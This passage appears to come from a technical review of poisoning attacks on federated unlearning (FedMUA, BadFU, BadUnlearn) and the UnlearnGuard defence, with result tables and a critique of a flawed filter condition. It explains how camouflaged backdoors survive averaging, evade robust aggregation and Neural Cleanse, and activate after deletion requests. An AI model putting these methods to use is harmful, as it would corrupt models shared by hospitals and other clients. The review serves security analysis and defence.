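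Shrinking updates can also harm honest clients. *FedMUA* names the interquartile range as its test for outliers, but describes every update above the upper quartile as malicious. About five of any 20 updates lie above the upper quartile, even when no one is attacking. With two malicious clients, the server would shrink at least three honest updates each round. These might well come from clients with unusual data, such as a hospital that treats a rare disease.

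The more common version of this test flags only values well above the upper quartile, so it would spare most honest clients. But an attacker who knew the threshold could keep each update just below it and compensate by using more clients or rounds. *FedMUA* does not test such an attacker.

### A backdoor that survives averaging

*BadFU* objects that *FedMUA*'s attacker asks to delete altered data that may never have been in the training set. A rule that clients can delete only examples they trained on could block this. *BadFU*'s attacker follows that rule by using a camouflaged backdoor and asking to delete the camouflage examples, which were in its training data.

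The tests used five clients, one of them malicious. In the main setting, each client's data came mostly from a few classes. The attacker held most of the examples of the class it wanted the trigger to produce, and a small set from every other class. It added the trigger to at most 1.7 per cent of all the training data, or 850 images on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on MNIST.

The next table gives the attack success rate with a small pixel pattern as the trigger and FedAvg as the aggregation rule.

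| Dataset and network | Before deletion | After full retraining | After FedEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two-layer network | 24.1% | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 19.9% | 92.0% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.6% | 99.3% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 11.3% | 91.0% | 49.2% |

Accuracy on clean images changed by less than two percentage points. A fainter trigger blended across the image was less effective on ResNet-18, where its success rate rose from 15.9 to 70.3 per cent after retraining. As with the central camouflaged attacks, exact unlearning gave the attacker the best results.

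The attack also worked with the other approximate methods. Its success rate rose from 24.1 to 60.1 per cent with FedU on MNIST, and from 14.7 to 85.6 per cent with SIFU on CIFAR-10. SIFU's certified removal offered no protection, because its guarantee does not cover the poisons.

Averaging doesn't disturb the balance between the two groups. If the malicious client has weight $p_1$, poisons and camouflages together contribute

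$$p_1(\nabla L_{\text{poison}} + \nabla L_{\text{camouflage}})$$

to each round's gradient. Dilution multiplies both terms by the same factor, so camouflages that cancel the poisons before averaging still cancel them afterwards. Deletion removes the second term, and the first returns in every round of retraining. The honest clients have no images with the trigger, so their data do little to correct the error.

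*BadFU* argues that averaging even helps the attacker before the deletion, because it weakens any part of the backdoor that the camouflages fail to hide. The tests of robust aggregation support this. On CIFAR-10, the success rate before deletion was 21.6 per cent under FedAvg, but only 6.6 per cent under the median rule and 7.2 per cent under the trimmed mean. After deletion, it rose to 96.3 per cent under the median rule and 77.0 per cent under the trimmed mean. The robust rules made the backdoor harder to notice in advance but did not prevent its activation.

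Hiding the backdoor was harder on CIFAR-100. With equal numbers of poisons and camouflages, the trigger worked 39.6 per cent of the time before deletion. Doubling the camouflages hid the backdoor better, reducing this rate to 26.8 per cent, and the trigger still worked 99.2 per cent of the time after retraining.

Deletion requests from an honest client did not activate the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate fell from 21.6 to 10.2 per cent after one such request. The attacker therefore keeps control of when the backdoor activates, at least in this test.

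Neural Cleanse failed to detect the hidden backdoor in a federated ResNet-18. But it also missed an ordinary backdoor that was already active, and it wrongly flagged a class in a clean model. This suggests the detector works poorly on federated models in general. *BadFU* proposes scanning the model again after unlearning and comparing the data in a deletion request with typical training data. The second check would require clients to reveal information that federated learning is meant to keep private.

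*BadFU*'s results for ResNet-18 with full retraining are almost the same as those Huang and colleagues got with a sticker-like trigger in a centrally trained CIFAR-10 model. However, the two attacks prepare their camouflages differently and use different amounts of data. *BadFU*'s experiments don't include the same network trained on the five clients' pooled data, so they can't show whether distributing the training made the attack easier or harder.

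### Interfering with the unlearning process itself

Some federated methods ask the remaining clients for new updates while the server removes another client's influence. A malicious client can attack through these updates without requesting any deletion. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that discovers malicious clients after training and tries to remove their influence. In the paper's attack, BadUnlearn, other malicious clients behave honestly during training, escape detection, and then try to keep the model poisoned during unlearning.

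Let $\hat w$ be the poisoned model and $g_i$ the update from client $i$. The attacker wants to minimise

$$\|\hat w - \text{Agg}(g_1, \dots, g_n)\|_2,$$

where Agg is the server's aggregation rule. Rules such as the median are difficult to optimise directly, so each malicious client sends $\hat w - \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\hat w)$ and the attacker searches for a good value of $\epsilon$.

The tests used MNIST and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious during training. The server excluded those 20 before unlearning, but a fifth of the remaining 80 attacked during unlearning. The table gives the share of test images that the model misclassified. UnlearnGuard, Wang and colleagues' defence, has one version that checks distances and another that checks directions.

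| Rule | Poisoned model | FedRecover, no further attack | FedRecover, BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard (distance), BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard (direction), BadUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 23% | 5% | 24% | 7% | 6% |
| Median | 41% | 11% | 39% | 14% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean | 20% | 15% | 23% | 14% | 6% |

FedRecover repaired most of the damage when the remaining clients were honest, except when the server used trimmed-mean aggregation. But BadUnlearn kept the error close to that of the original poisoned model. The attack was nearly as effective when the attacker knew neither the honest clients' updates nor the aggregation rule. If nobody had poisoned the original model, BadUnlearn did almost no harm, because it is designed to preserve whatever model the server already has.

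The attack was weaker when a smaller share of the clients was malicious. With FedRecover, the error was 12 per cent when 5 per cent of the clients were malicious and 89 per cent when half of them were. Robust aggregation also stopped a version of the attack meant to preserve a backdoor, because the median and trimmed mean had already kept the backdoor out during training. After unlearning, the backdoor worked 98 per cent of the time with FedAvg, but at most 3 per cent of the time with the median or trimmed mean.

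### How UnlearnGuard limits the clients' influence

UnlearnGuard reduces the server's need for new updates. The server stores every client's updates $\tilde g_i^t$ and the models $\tilde w^t$ from the original training. During unlearning, it estimates what client $i$ would now send by

$$\bar g_i^t = \tilde g_i^t + H_i^t(w^t - \tilde w^t).$$

The second term corrects the stored update for the difference between the new model $w^t$ and the old one. The server approximates the Hessian $H_i^t$ from how updates changed in previous rounds.

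The distance version accepts an estimate if its distance from every recent stored update is no more than the largest distance between any two of those updates. Suppose the recent updates were 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, so the limit is 0.4. An estimate of 1.3 is at most 0.3 from any stored update, so the server accepts it. An estimate of 1.6 is 0.6 from the first update, so the server requests a real update from the client. A malicious client can still interfere by sending a false one in response.

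The direction version is meant to accept an estimate if it points the same way as the stored updates. It uses the condition

$$\max_{t_1} \cos(\bar g_i^t, \tilde g_i^{t_1}) \le \max_{t_2, t_3} \cos(\tilde g_i^{t_2}, \tilde g_i^{t_3}).$$

As printed, this condition can't reject anything. The right-hand side allows $t_2 = t_3$, and the cosine between an update and itself is 1, the highest possible value. Even if $t_2$ and $t_3$ had to differ, an estimate pointing in the opposite direction would pass, because its cosine would be low.

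If the tests followed the printed formula, the server would have asked for real updates only in the first five of 2,000 rounds. Malicious clients would then have had almost no chance to send anything, which could explain why this version resisted attack so well even if checking directions did nothing.

Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knows all the clients' updates, the aggregation rule and the filter. With the distance version, the error was 6 per cent with FedAvg, 16 per cent with the median and 15 per cent with the trimmed mean. With the direction version, it was 5, 8 and 7 per cent. These figures differ from the results against BadUnlearn by at most 2 percentage points, which is good evidence of robustness on MNIST, the only dataset tested.

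The accompanying theorem bounds the distance between the unlearned model and one trained from scratch, but it provides less assurance because it assumes a strongly convex loss and the detection of all malicious clients during the original training. The BadUnlearn attacker violates the second assumption by staying inactive until unlearning begins. The defence also needs up to 200 gigabytes of storage for a small network with 100 clients.

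### When dilution fails

Dilution offers little protection when there are few clients. In a group of five hospitals with equal amounts of data, one malicious hospital has a fifth of the weight, which was enough in *BadFU* to plant a backdoor. A network of thousands of phones is harder to attack. *BadFU* acknowledges that each client in such a network takes part in fewer rounds and honest clients counteract the attack more strongly, so the attacker would need more advanced poisoning methods.

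Judging an attacker's influence by the number of clients can also understate it if the attacker holds most of one class. Suppose ten clients each have 5,000 images, and 5,000 of the combined images show a rare disease. If the malicious client holds 3,500 of those, it has a tenth of the overall weight but 70 per cent of the images of the disease. If what the model learns about the disease from that client shifts by $v$, the resulting shift in the combined model is closer to $0.7v$ than to $v/10$.

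Such a client might not need poisons or altered images, because it could ask to delete its 3,500 genuine images and leave the model only 1,500 from which to learn the disease. Robust aggregation would not help, because it filters the updates that clients send and can't replace missing data. Keeping the model accurate would require new images of the disease from other clients.

An attacker can also increase its share by registering many clients. In an open network of phones, one person might control hundreds of accounts, each sending an ordinary-looking update. A group of hospitals or banks can verify its members more easily, but each member also has more weight.
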